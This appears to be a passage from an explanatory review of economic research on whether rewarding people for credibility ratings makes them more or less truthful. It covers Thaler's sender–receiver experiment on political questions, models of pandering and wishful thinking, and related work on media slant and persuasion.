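A wrong "blue" report should count less against a reporter when reporters often lie, because the reporter may have seen an informative orange shell and hidden it. Yet evaluators punished wrong reports more harshly under the stronger prior, where reporters lied more. Their assessments imply that the median evaluator thought reporters were truthful 65 percent of the time under the stronger prior and 50 percent under the weaker one. Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave this way if they mistook accuracy for honesty. When 80 percent of cores are blue, a reporter who always says "blue" is usually right and so looks truthful.

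This mistake reduced the incentive to lie, because liars sometimes say "blue" when the core is orange and are penalized heavily for it, but not by enough to make honesty the better choice with the stronger prior. With the weaker prior, evaluators' behaviour made honesty more profitable than lying, but only by about 2 cents after an orange shell, and reporters may not have noticed.

In another treatment, 47 new reporters faced a computer that took every report at face value. With the weaker prior, they chose the truthful plan about 66 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent against human evaluators. With the stronger prior, the rate did not change significantly. Another 48 reporters faced computers that started out neutral about whether to trust reports and learned from experience, and these reporters behaved just like those with human evaluators. So trust can make reporters more honest,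 but only when the prior is weak enough, and trust doesn't easily develop through repeated play.

The evaluators in this experiment always saw the core before giving their assessment, which gave reporters their main reason to be truthful. Senders have less reason to be honest when receivers have to rate a message before the facts are known.

### Trying to look unbiased

A sender may avoid an answer because of the kind of person who usually gives it. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagined a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. The policy maker she advises would take her view seriously, but a racist would also oppose affirmative action, so honest advice would make him more likely to think she is racist. If she cares enough about her reputation, she will recommend affirmative action anyway. Because he understands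 this, he learns nothing from her recommendation, even when she means it.

In Morris's model, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser has a signal that is usually right. A good adviser wants the same decision as the decision maker, while a bad one always wants him to lean towards 1. The decision maker acts on the advice, sees the true state and updates his opinion of the adviser. They then repeat these steps once with a new state.

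Suppose an adviser's signal is right 75 percent of the time, and the receiver thinks she is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose also that good advisers tell the truth and bad ones always say 1. If she says 1 and the state is 1, the probability that she is good falls from 0.5 to 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.43. If she says 1 and is wrong, it falls to 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. If she says 0, it rises to 1 whether or not she is right, because only good advisers ever say 0. Saying 1 therefore damages her reputation even when she is right. By contrast, a correct prediction always helps the reputation of Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts when the evaluator expects the truth.

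She still has a reason to be honest, because she wants the current decision to go well. In this example, if a bad adviser cares equally about both decisions, a good adviser who has seen a 1 should lie only if the second decision matters to her about 12 times as much as the first. She would lie for a public-spirited reason, protecting her reputation only so that he will listen to her useful advice later.

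Morris shows that no information gets through in the first round when the later decision matters enough. As good advisers avoid saying 1, saying it becomes more suspicious, until bad advisers have no reason to say it either and all advisers send the same message. But reputations can also make biased advisers more careful and help the decision maker find out whom he is dealing with, and either benefit can outweigh the loss of information. Morris adds that good advisers are more likely to be distinguishable from bad ones if they like telling the truth for its own sake, a preference that τ represents in Thaler's game.

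The two states are equally likely here, so the adviser cannot pander by repeating the answer the receiver expects. Instead, she panders to the receiver's beliefs about people who say 1. Similarly, someone posting political news might avoid a true statement because it sounds like the other party's propaganda.

The truth can look suspicious because it benefits the speaker. In *Lying to Appear Honest*, Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso (2020) asked 115 Israeli lawyers to imagine having told a client to expect 60 to 90 hours of work. Of those who then read that the work had taken 90 hours, 18 percent said they would bill for fewer. In another study, 149 students played dice and coin games in private and earned money for each win they reported. The software gave half of them a perfect score, and 24 percent of this group reported fewer wins than they had, compared with 4 percent of the students whose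 results were left to chance. Barron (2019), an earlier paper with the same title, also found that people report a worse result when their true one looks too good.

Like some of the liars in the die-roll studies, the students who hid a perfect score avoided the best-paying report because it would look dishonest, even though for them it was true. This is strong evidence that wanting to seem honest can make at least a minority of people less honest, even when they aren't paid for being believed. The students only had to realise that an observer would think a perfect score unlikely, and didn't have to guess anyone's politics or hopes.

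### Newspapers and their readers

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what a sender knew, so they can't easily tell pandering from honest error. Gentzkow and Shapiro partly avoided this problem in *What Drives Media Slant?* (a 2006 working paper, published in 2010) by measuring how closely each American newspaper's wording resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. For example, a newspaper that writes "death tax" instead of "estate tax" sounds more Republican.

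They then estimated how much a newspaper's slant affects readers' demand for it, and calculated the most profitable slant for each newspaper. Readers had an economically significant preference for news that leaned towards their own politics, and newspapers responded strongly to it. Readers' preferences accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant, while who owned the newspaper explained far less. This is evidence against the idea that newspapers mainly reflect their owners' views, although most of the variation remains unexplained.

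It is weaker evidence that newspapers pander to readers' prior beliefs. A newspaper can use either name for the tax without misstating a fact. The newspapers were also responding to sales, which depend on more than credibility. Readers may buy like-minded news because it fits what they already believe and so seems more accurate, as *Media Bias and Reputation* assumes, or because they enjoy reading that their side is right. Readers' politics usually reflect both their beliefs and their wishes, and data on sales and slant can't easily separate the two.

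## The view that senders report what receivers want to believe

If the receiver is Bayesian, truth-telling is an equilibrium of the rating game whatever his prior. Thaler's only change is to give this receiver a preference for one of the answers. Truth-telling is then no longer an equilibrium if the sender cares enough about her rating.

### A receiver with a favourite answer

From here on, the high answer is the one the receiver wants to be true, such as "greater than 213" for a Republican on the Texas question. The receiver therefore welcomes a "high" message and finds a "low" one unwelcome.

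The economists Bénabou and Tirole describe motivated beliefs as the result of a usually implicit trade-off between accuracy and desirability. Thaler's model represents accuracy by the receiver's earnings under the quadratic rule. For desirability, it adds λa to his payoff when he rates a welcome message and λ(1 − a) when he rates an unwelcome one, so he gains by believing good news and doubting bad news. When λ is zero, both terms disappear and the receiver is a Bayesian.

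Suppose he reads a welcome message and Bayes' rule gives it a probability p of being true. His expected payoff from a rating of a is

1 − p(1 − p) − (a − p)² + λa.

If he moves his rating slightly above p, he loses almost nothing in accuracy, because the penalty is the square of a small number, but he gains λ for each unit of movement. As he moves further, the penalty grows at a rate of 2(a − p), and he stops when this equals λ. The same reasoning applies in reverse to unwelcome messages, so his ratings are

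a = p + λ/2 for a welcome message, and

a = p − λ/2 for an unwelcome one,

except that he can't go above 1 or below 0.

With a λ of 0.2, a receiver who should rate a message at 0.7 rates it 0.8 if it is welcome and 0.6 if it is not. Either way, the distortion lowers his expected earnings by only 0.01, out of a maximum of 1. With a λ of 0.6, the ratings are 1 and 0.4, and the loss is 0.09. The model requires only that people act as if they got some benefit from believing what they like, not that they do this calculation consciously.

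The shift of λ/2 does not depend on how good the evidence is. Even when an unwelcome message is certain to be true by Bayes' rule, the receiver rates it at only 1 − λ/2.

### When honesty stops paying

Suppose the receiver expects the truth in both states. He rates a "high" message 1, because he can't go any higher, and a "low" message 1 − λ/2. A sender who has seen the high state tells the truth, which is also what he wants to hear. If she has seen the low state, she earns γ(1 − λ/2) + τ by telling the truth and γ by lying. She is honest if

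τ/γ ≥ λ/2.

She has to choose before she sees his rating, so the λ that matters here is the one she expects him to have.

Only the receiver's doubt about bad news affects this condition. His enthusiasm for good news makes no difference, since he would fully believe a "high" message anyway. Thaler notes that the predictions are similar if people discount bad news more than they inflate good news.

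The prior π does not appear in the condition either. A Republican may be fairly sure that the Texas rate is below 213, but if the sender expects him to resist hearing it, she still has a reason to say "greater than". The view therefore differs from the idea that senders repeat what receivers already believe.

The truthful equilibrium can disappear even if both players know exactly how biased the receiver is. If λ is 0.6 and τ is 1, truth-telling is an equilibrium only when γ is at most about 3.33. Suppose γ is 4 and π is 0.5. In one equilibrium, the sender always tells the truth in the high state but says "high" about 54 percent of the time in the low state. The receiver knows that a "high" message, the one he welcomes, is true with probability only 0.65, but he rates it 0.95. A "low" message is always true, and he rates it 0.7. In the low state, the sender earns 3.8 whether she lies or tells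 the truth, so she is willing to mix.

With a prior above 0.65, she can go further and always say "high". This pooling looked fragile with a Bayesian receiver because an unexpected "low" message would probably have persuaded him. This receiver would rate that message at most 0.7, even if he worked out that it must be true, which is too low to make her stop lying. Always saying "low" is much harder to sustain with this receiver. When γ is 4, it can be an equilibrium only if π is at most 0.15, compared with 0.75 for a Bayesian receiver.

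### Two opinions of the same bias

The sender and receiver may disagree about how biased the receiver is. Psychologists have found that people tend to think they are less biased than others, which they call the bias blind spot. Thaler therefore assumes that the sender thinks the receiver's λ is larger than the receiver himself thinks it is. In his model, the receiver also believes that the sender shares his estimate, and the sender knows he believes this.

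The model leaves open which of them is right. If the receiver knows his own λ, she is too cynical about him. If he flatters himself, she may have judged him correctly. (Thaler's experiments later asked both sides what they expected.)

Thaler models this situation with what he calls a motivated equilibrium, because an ordinary equilibrium would require the receiver to be right about the sender's strategy. The definition starts from an imaginary game in which everyone agrees with the receiver about his λ. The receiver expects the sender to follow an equilibrium strategy of that game and rates her messages accordingly, although his real λ distorts the ratings. The real sender knows what he expects, predicts his ratings from her own, higher estimate of λ, and sends the message she thinks will bring her the highest payoff. A motivated equilibrium always exists because the imaginary game always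 has an equilibrium.

If neither player randomises, there are six possible motivated equilibria. In three of them, the receiver correctly expects the sender to tell the truth, always say "high" or always say "low". In the other three, he wrongly expects "low" in at least one state where she says "high", and never makes the opposite mistake. In the most plausible of these, he expects the truth in both states, but she always says "high", the welcome message. This equilibrium exists when τ/γ lies between half of his estimate of λ and half of hers.

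Suppose τ is 1, the sender expects the receiver's λ to be 0.6, and the receiver thinks it is 0.2. She expects him to rate an unwelcome truth 0.7, but he thinks she expects 0.9. The table shows her payoffs in the low state from both points of view, assuming that he expects honesty.

| γ | Lie | Truth, as she sees it | Truth, as he thinks she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
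| 12 | 12 | 9.4 | 11.8 |

When γ is 2, the sender tells the truth, as the receiver expects. When γ is 4, she lies, but he still expects the truth because he thinks her payoff is 4.6 from honesty and 4 from lying. When γ is 12, the reward is large enough that he recognizes her temptation to lie and stops expecting honesty. He is mistaken about her only when γ is between about 3.33 and 10.

His mistake lowers his earnings. If γ is 4 and π is 0.5, he rates every "high" message 1, although half of them are false, and earns 0.5 on average. He could have earned 0.75 by ignoring the messages and rating each one 0.5. The sender may also earn less. If his λ is 0.2, he would have rated an unwelcome truth 0.9, and telling it would have earned her 4.6 instead of 4. She may not learn this even with practice, because she can't see how he would rate bad news if she never delivers any.

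This outcome depends heavily on what the receiver thinks the sender thinks of him. Thaler notes that the receiver might instead realise that the sender acts on the higher estimate, but still consider himself less biased than that. He would then expect the lies, so a reward could make him more suspicious of welcome messages. Another explanation for the mismatch is that receivers are worse at strategic reasoning than senders. Thaler finds this hard to rule out but less plausible, because the experiment assigned the two roles at random and there is no obvious reason why people would reason less well as receivers.

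### Three predictions

Thaler draws three predictions from the model. A rating incentive of intermediate size should make senders less truthful than no incentive would, but should not change how receivers rate them. This is the harmful case from the table, where senders respond to the reward and receivers do not notice.

The view also predicts that lies will run in one direction, toward what receivers want to believe. Receivers will trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, even though the welcome messages are less reliable. When γ is 4 in the example, the receiver fully believes a message that the sender would have sent regardless, and would have marked down the one message that only an honest sender had reason to send.

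When γ is zero, only τ affects senders' payoffs, so they should ignore how biased they think the receiver is and tell a Republican and a Democrat the same thing. A sender who simply enjoyed giving people good news would still tell them different things.

The first prediction is only that unnoticed lying is possible, because at the same γ the game can also have an equilibrium in which the receiver realises that the sender always says "high". In the model, a slight increase in γ can turn a perfectly honest sender into one who always says "high". But real senders surely differ in how much they value honesty. If they all expect a λ of 0.6 and γ is 4, those with a τ below 1.2 will lie about bad news and the rest will not. A group's truthfulness should therefore decline gradually as the reward grows, and a fairly small average effect would be consistent with the theory.

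Priors still matter. When γ is large enough to allow pooling, the sender is somewhat more likely to say "high" if the receiver already leans that way. Thaler claims that receivers' wishes matter separately from their priors, and that they may offer another explanation for some earlier findings about news outlets that slant their reports towards their audience's beliefs.

### Persuading a wishful thinker

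A sender in the rating game chooses her message after she has seen the state. A large branch of economics instead studies senders who can commit in advance to a policy for what they will report in each state. Because the receiver knows the policy and can trust the sender to follow it, he knows exactly how strong each message is as evidence, and any error comes from how he processes it. These senders want the receiver to do something, such as invest or get treatment, and not just to believe them.

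One way to model wishful thinking is to let the receiver choose the belief that maximizes his expected payoff minus a penalty, which grows as the belief moves away from the Bayesian one. Suppose the penalty is based on relative entropy, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Then, for a given action, the receiver multiplies the Bayesian probability of each state by e^(ρu), where u is his payoff in that state and ρ is the strength of his wishfulness, and rescales the results to add up to 1. He makes the same choices as a Bayesian whose payoffs are e^(ρu) instead of u.

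Suppose a receiver can invest in a business that has a 0.2 chance of success. He gains 1 if it succeeds, loses 1 if it fails, and gets nothing if he stays out. A Bayesian invests if the chance of success is at least 0.5. With a ρ of 1, a wishful receiver invests if the Bayesian probability is at least 0.27, because he dwells on the possible gain.

A promoter who wants a receiver to invest can commit to recommending every business that will succeed and some that will fail. If the receiver is a Bayesian, the promoter can recommend 25 percent of the failures. Half of her recommendations are then good, which is just enough to persuade him, and he invests 40 percent of the time. If he is wishful, she can recommend 68 percent of the failures, and he invests 74 percent of the time. The Bayesian breaks even on average, while the wishful receiver loses 0.34, though he would have stayed out and lost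 nothing without advice.

Wishful thinking can also make persuasion harder. Suppose the prior probability of a disease outbreak is 0.2, and an unprotected person loses 4 if it happens. A treatment costs 1 and protects completely. A Bayesian would take it if the probability of an outbreak were at least 0.25, but a wishful receiver with a ρ of 1 takes it only if that probability is at least 0.64. Without the treatment, he has a strong motive to believe there will be no outbreak. If the Bayesian probability is 0.5, he believes it is about 0.02.

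A health agency that wants people to take a treatment can persuade a Bayesian even if it warns him in every outbreak and 75 percent of the time when there is none. A wishful receiver would ignore such unreliable warnings. To persuade him, the agency has to issue false alarms only about 14 percent of the time when there is no outbreak. He then takes the treatment 31 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the Bayesian. His average loss is also lower, at 0.31 compared with 0.8, because the Bayesian takes more treatments he doesn't need. The wishful receiver gets more accurate warnings because he is harder to frighten, at least when the agency knows this about him.

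Which of these cases applies depends on the receiver's payoffs. He leans towards the action with the best possible outcome, and also towards the action whose payoff varies most with the state, because a rosier belief about that action makes the most difference to how he feels. Investing has both features in the first example, and going without treatment has both in the second. When the features belong to different actions, a mildly wishful person leans towards the one with the wider range of payoffs, and a strongly wishful person towards the one with the best possible outcome.

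Unlike Thaler's λ, this kind of wishful thinking works by multiplication, which can't change a probability of 0 or 1, so a receiver who is certain of something stays certain, however much he dislikes it. In the rating game, such a receiver would rate unwelcome messages 1 if he expected the truth, and honesty would still be an equilibrium for any γ. Thaler's strongest result, that truthful equilibria can disappear, therefore depends on receivers doubting bad news even when they have no reason to. Kunda found evidence that people need a seemingly reasonable justification for what they want to believe, which suggests that such doubt may be uncommon.

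However, even a little reasonable doubt on the receiver's part can tempt the sender to lie again. Suppose the receiver thinks that one message in ten is wrong, whichever answer it gives, and that his wishes triple the odds he assigns to the high answer. He then rates a welcome message 0.96 and an unwelcome one 0.75. A sender with a τ of 1 will lie about bad news if γ is more than about 4.7. People are rarely certain that a stranger is telling the truth about politics, so the practical conclusion does not depend much on which model of the bias is right.

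### When the sender misjudges the receiver

Thaler's sender may be wrong about the receiver's bias, and in his game this can leave both of them worse off. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) studied a sender who can commit to a policy but doesn't know how her audience reacts to evidence. Their receiver updates too little, but he doesn't favour either answer. His new belief is α times the Bayesian posterior plus (1 − α) times his prior, so he is Bayesian when α is 1 and ignores every message when α is 0. Their running example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud, where some merchants take a warning seriously and others mostly stick to their first impression.

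Pan and colleagues prove that such a receiver is never worse off on average than he would be with no messages. This is because, if he acts on a warning after watering it down, the full evidence must favour acting even more strongly. A wishful receiver can end up worse off, as the investor did, because he can act on evidence that does not justify it. The receiver in Thaler's harmful case can also end up worse off, because he trusts a policy of honesty that the sender never promised to follow.

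It is less clear whether he gains from a sender who understands him. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the receiver starts with a probability of 0.1 that the state is 1. He does nothing if his belief is below 0.2, takes a moderate action between 0.2 and 0.5, and a drastic one above that. The sender earns 2 from the moderate action and 10 from the drastic one. If she assumes he is a Bayesian, she sends a message that should raise his belief to 0.5, which she can do 20 percent of the time.

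With an α of 0.2, that message moves the receiver's belief only to 0.18, so he does nothing and gains nothing. A sender who knew his α would give up on persuading him to take the drastic action and send evidence strong enough to raise a Bayesian's belief to 0.6. That would be just enough to persuade him to take the moderate action. His expected payoff would then be 1/3, and the sender would also do better than she does without knowing his α.

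If the receiver's α is 1/3, the message meant for a Bayesian moves his belief to about 0.23, so he takes the moderate action and his expected payoff is 0.3. A sender who knew his α could persuade him with weaker evidence, enough to raise a Bayesian's belief to 0.4. She could then persuade him more often, but he would make more mistakes, and his expected payoff would fall to 0.25. He does better here when the sender mistakes him for a Bayesian, because a sender who knows his α gives him only as much evidence as she needs to persuade him.

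She can also learn about him over many rounds by watching what he does. In the method that Pan and colleagues propose, she starts with evidence strong enough to persuade him, if he can be persuaded at all, and weakens it in small steps until he stops acting on it. The steps become much finer each time she narrows down his α. She starts with strong evidence because evidence that is a little too strong reduces her payoff only slightly, whereas evidence that is slightly too weak fails to persuade him at all. Over T rounds, her total loss compared with a sender who knew α from the start grows only in proportion to log log T. A sender in the rating game could learn about λ too, but she would sometimes have to send bad news to find out how the receiver rates it.

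### Politicians and voters who prefer good news

Politicians often have to decide whether to give voters bad news, which their policies can reveal even if they never say it. A government that raises the pension age, for example, also tells people that pensions are in trouble. Lévy (2014), in *Soothing politics*, modelled voters who learn something about an issue but can ignore it when it threatens their optimism. Voters who ignore it don't see why a reform was necessary, so they give the politician no credit for courage.

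In a 2010 version of the paper, Lévy pointed out that politics is especially prone to motivated beliefs. One vote rarely decides a large election, so a voter loses almost nothing by deceiving himself. Honest politics can still survive, because voters draw inferences from the policies they see and have less incentive to ignore bad news when they expect politicians to deal with problems well. In one equilibrium, voters accept the facts and support politicians who carry out the best policies. In another, politicians avoid reforms that would reveal bad news, and voters stay comfortably uninformed. Both equilibria are possible because voters' and politicians' behaviour reinforce each other.

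Thaler calls his own setting starker than Lévy's because truthful equilibria can be impossible in it. This difference depends more on whether the bias can change than on how much people lose by deceiving themselves. Lévy's voters become more realistic when politicians do, whereas λ is a fixed trait, so a receiver in the rating game marks a sender down for bad news even if she is always honest. The losses from self-deception don't explain the difference, since Thaler's receivers lose money when they are wrong and Lévy's voters lose almost nothing.

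The bias seems unlikely to be constant. Bénabou and Tirole argue that motivated beliefs respond to what people gain or lose by holding them and to how much is at stake. Denter (2024) applies a similar idea to elections in which climate change is an issue and voters suffer in advance when the future looks grim. If the losses these voters expect from severe climate change are large enough, they do best to ignore bad news about it.

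If λ rises with the stakes in this way, the effect of the same reward could vary considerably between questions. With τ = 1, a sender who expects λ = 0.2 stays honest until γ reaches 10, but one who expects λ = 0.6 stays honest only until γ reaches about 3.33. A platform that rewarded credibility equally on every topic might therefore get honest reports on minor topics but comforting falsehoods on the topics that frighten people most.

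## Do rating incentives make senders less truthful? The main experiment

Each of the three views implies a different response to paying senders for high ratings. If ratings keep senders honest, senders should lie less. If senders report what receivers already believe, they should lie more to receivers whose priors favour the false answer, whatever party those receivers support. If senders report what receivers want to believe, they should lie more to misaligned receivers even when the priors are the same. Thaler designed his main experiment to tell these responses apart and preregistered his analysis plan.

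### The game and the reward

In September 2021, he recruited 750 Americans through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. All of them said they used Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, Reddit or LinkedIn at least once a month. Half were Democrats and half Republicans, counting independents who leaned towards a party. Everyone played a practice round in both roles, then learned whether they had been randomly assigned to be a sender or a receiver for the rest of the experiment.

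The experiment covered twelve political topics. On eight of them, subjects judged whether a number was above or below a target. Besides crime in Texas, these topics were violent crime under Donald Trump, discrimination against job applicants with Black-sounding names, the politics of journalists, COVID-19 lockdowns, Australia's gun laws, unemployment and wage growth. On the other four, subjects judged whether a quotation from Trump or Joe Biden was accurate. The experiment also included neutral questions, such as how far north the centre of the continental United States lies.

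Each numerical political question had two possible targets, so the same fact could be good or bad news for either party. In the Texas question, the true rate was 96.2 per 100,000. If the target was 213, the correct answer was "less than", which Thaler expected Republicans to dislike. If the target was 90, the correct answer was "greater than", which he expected them to welcome. A difference in how senders treat the two parties is therefore unlikely to come from something peculiar about the topics.

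In the seven numerical rounds, the sender saw the question, the correct answer and a table with eleven rows, one for each prior the receiver might have stated, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. She chose a message for every row. On about two-thirds of the questions she also learned the receiver's party. On the rest, she knew only that he was equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican. This strategy method produced eleven choices per question and made it possible to see how the same sender treats receivers who differ only in their priors. In the four quotation rounds, she learned the receiver's party but not his prior, and chose one message.

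Chance also decided how senders earned money. For 124 of them, a higher truthfulness rating meant a better chance of the large bonus. Another 125 earned nothing from their messages, although they could still win a bonus by predicting receivers' behaviour correctly at the end. (The remaining 126 competed to seem more truthful than another sender.)

The expected reward was small. Only ten of the 750 subjects received a bonus, and a single response determined whether it was $100 or $10. Suppose lying raised a sender's rating by 30 percentage points on every question. If she was one of the ten and one of her messages determined her bonus, lying would add $27 to it on average. Before the draw, her lies were worth at most 36 cents in expectation.

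### More lies when ratings pay

Senders without the reward chose the false message 21 percent of the time on political questions. The reward raised this by 7.3 percentage points, or 34 percent. The standard error is about 2.6 points, so the data are compatible with an increase of about 2 to 12 points. They are hard to reconcile with no effect, and even harder to reconcile with an improvement in honesty.

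The reward was randomly assigned, so this comparison identifies its effect. The two groups were similar in age, education, race, party and performance on a short reasoning test. The largest imbalance was in gender, with women making up 62 percent of the unrewarded senders and 52 percent of the rewarded ones. Thaler adjusted for these characteristics, but the estimates were almost the same without the adjustments.

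The result counts against the view that ratings keep senders honest. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's students were at least as honest when their pay depended on being believed as when it didn't, but they expected listeners to find true stories more convincing. Thaler's senders could see from a receiver's prior, and often from his party, that he might find the truth harder to believe than a false message.

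The reward increased false messages most when the receiver was misaligned, by 10.7 points. On the other political questions, where the truth suited the receiver's party or the sender didn't know the receiver's party, the estimated increase was 5.1 points and was not statistically significant at the usual level. Thaler concludes that misaligned receivers drive the overall effect. That is a little too strong, since 5.1 points is not trivial and the reward may also have led senders to lie for reasons unrelated to party.

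The reward also roughly halved the share of senders who never sent a false message on the numerical political questions, from 43 percent to 21 percent. This is a demanding standard, because the average sender made 57 such choices and a single false message was enough to fail it. Still, the reward seems to have worked mainly by getting people who would otherwise have been honest or nearly so to lie, rather than by making habitual liars lie more. The model implies this pattern if senders differ in τ.

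Thaler (2025), a later version of the paper, says more bluntly that the incentives "backfire". It gives the same explanation as the September 2023 version, which is the source of the detailed estimates.

### Separating party from prior

The eleven rows of the table make it possible to separate the effect of a receiver's party from that of his prior. Thaler estimated an equation of the form

chance of lying = β₁ × (receiver is misaligned) + β₂ × (receiver's prior on the false answer) + adjustments for the sender, question and round.

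Because the equation adjusts for the sender, it compares each person's choices with her other choices, so it doesn't matter that some people lie more than others. β₁ is the effect of facing a misaligned receiver when the prior is the same, and β₂ is the effect of moving the receiver from certainty about the true answer to certainty about the false one. The table gives β₁ for three comparisons, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

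| Extra lying to misaligned receivers, compared with | With the reward | Without the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers whose party favours the truth | 7.1 (3.2) | 0.5 (3.2) |
| Receivers whose party is hidden | 7.2 (2.3) | −3.8 (3.0) |
| Neutral questions | 4.9 (2.9) | −1.1 (2.4) |

The first row is the most direct test of whether senders cater to receivers' wishes. It compares two receivers who state the same prior, one who would welcome the truth and one who would not. Rewarded senders lied 7.1 points more often to the receiver who would not welcome it.

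The second row measures the effect of a sender learning that her receiver is misaligned. It is almost the same size as the first, which implies that rewarded senders treated receivers of unknown party much like those who would welcome the truth. The model predicts something similar. If a sender doesn't know which answer the receiver prefers, she has no reason to expect him to distrust the truth more than a lie. Learning that he would welcome the truth adds to her reasons for telling it, so she has a reason to change her message only if she learns that he would dislike it.

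The third row is weaker evidence. Its estimate for rewarded senders is only marginally significant, partly because these senders also lied a good deal on neutral questions, such as how far north the centre of the country is. The averages Thaler reports imply that roughly 30 percent of messages on neutral questions were false with the reward, and roughly 20 percent without it. If this rough calculation is right, the reward also led to lies that had nothing to do with party.

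Rewarded senders lied far more often to a receiver who was sure of the false answer than to one who was sure of the true answer (β₂ in the first comparison was 24.8 points). Without the reward, the difference was 6.3 points and not statistically significant. The second view, that senders report what receivers already believe, therefore explains part of the results.

The receiver's party had the same effect as a change of 29 percentage points in his prior (7.1/24.8). Real Democrats and Republicans differed by less. On average, receivers gave a probability of 58.7 percent to the answer that suited their party, so a typical misaligned receiver gave the false answer 58.7 percent and a typical receiver on the other side gave it 41.3 percent. Multiplied by β₂, this 17.4-point difference adds about 4 points to the lying, compared with about 7 from party alone. Both motives therefore seem to matter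 in practice, wishes somewhat more.

The experiment includes unrewarded senders to rule out other reasons for catering to a receiver's party. Senders might enjoy telling people what they want to hear, or feel that they ought to respond when they read "The receiver is a Republican" on the screen. Either would also affect senders without the reward, but their gap in the first row is only 0.5 points.

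However, this gap is too imprecise to be conclusive on its own, because its standard error allows for anything from about −6 to 7 points. The answer depends on the difference between the two groups. Thaler tested this difference directly, combining the numerical and quotation questions, and found that the reward increased the party gap by 8.8 points (standard error 4.0), which is significant at the 5 percent level but not by a wide margin.

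In the quotation rounds, rewarded senders also lied more often when the receiver was misaligned, by 21.4 points, compared with 1.8 points for unrewarded senders. The gap for rewarded senders is so much larger here partly because they couldn't see the receiver's prior and presumably used his party to guess it. The questions were also different, so the whole increase can't be attributed to hiding the prior.

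### Lies without a reward

In the model, senders who aren't rewarded for ratings never lie, but in the experiment they lied in about one choice in five. Party loyalty explains some of this. They sent the false message 5.3 points more often when it suited their own party, even after Thaler controlled for the receiver's party. Without that control, they were 38 percent more likely to lie when the truth went against their party than when it favoured it. Given an overall lying rate of 21 percent, this implies rates of about 25 percent and 18 percent, respectively.

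Partisanship therefore can't be the main reason for these lies. Unrewarded senders sent false messages about 18 percent of the time even when the truth suited them, and they lied about as often on neutral questions. Thaler suggests that some senders clicked at random or misread the answer, and that others may have disagreed with their receivers about what the messages meant. Careless clicking seems likely to explain much of the lying, since most unrewarded senders rarely or never lied and a minority must have sent most of the false messages.

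With the reward, senders lied only 1.0 point more often when the false answer suited their own party. This gap is not statistically significantly different from the gap without the reward, so this experiment doesn't establish that the money made senders set aside their own politics and attend to the receiver's. In Thaler's second experiment, which had more senders, the own-party gap was 19 points without the reward and 7 with it, a significant difference. A rating incentive may therefore partly replace the sender's political bias with the receiver's, though it still increases the total number of lies.

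Senders also sent false messages less often to people from their own party (23 percent of the time) than to people from the other party (28 percent). This looks like ordinary favouritism towards one's own group, and allowing for it does not change the main results.

Other research suggests that people favour their own side when they can withhold facts. Ndiaye (2026), in *Who Should Know What and Why?*, gave 1,200 American adults the correct answers to four questions about immigration. Each sender then decided which answers to pass on to receivers who had got them wrong or didn't know. Nobody paid the senders for being believed, and receivers didn't know that senders might withhold information. Senders passed on more than 80 percent of the facts, even when these went against their own views, but they were about 8 percentage points more likely to share a fact that supported those views.

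This gap grew to about 16 points when the receiver would go on to divide a donation between a group that favours immigration and one that opposes it. The increase came mainly from senders who held back unwelcome facts. Ndiaye's senders were trying to influence a receiver's decision, whereas the receivers in Thaler's game had no political decision to make, so Thaler's estimate of own-party lying may be too low for situations in which beliefs affect votes or donations. However, Ndiaye measures whether people withhold true facts, and many people who would withhold an awkward statistic would not state the opposite.

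People on social media do seem to respond to their audience without a formal reward. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) reports a study of 1,308 Twitter users and two online experiments with more than 3,300 participants, and finds that people's sense of having a politically like-minded audience is a key driver of partisan sharing. Thaler's unrewarded senders, however, ignored the receiver's party. These results are hard to reconcile unless followers' approval is itself a reward. Thaler's senders had no followers to please, since they wrote to different strangers in different rounds. The unrewarded group is a good baseline for measuring the payment's effect, but it is probably a poor model of a social network without credibility scores.

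### Weak points in the design

Payment by lottery should keep senders' dislike of risk from affecting their choices, as it does for receivers' ratings. But some people also dislike not knowing the odds, and Thaler acknowledges that they may hedge. A sender who couldn't tell how receivers would react might send different messages in different rows to avoid being wrong in all of them. This hedging would produce false messages without any pandering and could account for part of the 7.3 points, but it would not explain why senders lied more to misaligned receivers.

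The instructions are a more serious concern. On each question, rewarded senders read that they would do best to choose a message the receiver would think truthful. This encourages people to treat the task as guessing what the receiver will believe, though it doesn't recommend lying. All subjects also knew that everyone would get the correct answers at the end, so a lie would mislead a receiver for only a few minutes. Both features probably made lying easier than it is in ordinary life. But a few cents is much less than many people stand to gain from a credible reputation, so it isn't clear whether the experiment overstates or understates the effect of real ratings.

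Senders gave their messages in a table with eleven rows, which is an odd format. Thaler worried that so many choices would overwhelm people and make them click more or less at random. That would push the share of false messages towards 50 percent in both groups and hide any difference between them. The effects did not change noticeably over the course of the experiment, so tiredness was probably not important. The quotation rounds are more reassuring, because senders made a single choice there and still catered to the receiver's party when they had the reward.

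The table also gives equal weight to every prior, including extreme ones that few receivers held. If senders had lied mostly in the rows for receivers certain of the false answer, the averages would exaggerate how many lies receivers would see. Thaler therefore repeated the analysis with each row weighted by how often senders would meet a receiver with that prior, and the results were much the same.

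Thaler's coding of what each party wants to believe is partly guesswork. He assumes, for example, that Democrats would like lockdowns to have stopped most of the spread of COVID-19 and that Republicans would like the opposite. If he had a topic the wrong way round, senders who catered to receivers would seem to do the reverse, and the estimated effect would shrink. But receivers' priors leaned towards the answer he had assigned to their party on almost every topic, and his separate study of trust in news also supports the coding on several of these topics. Senders' choices depend most on which answer they thought receivers wanted, and some senders may have disagreed with his coding.

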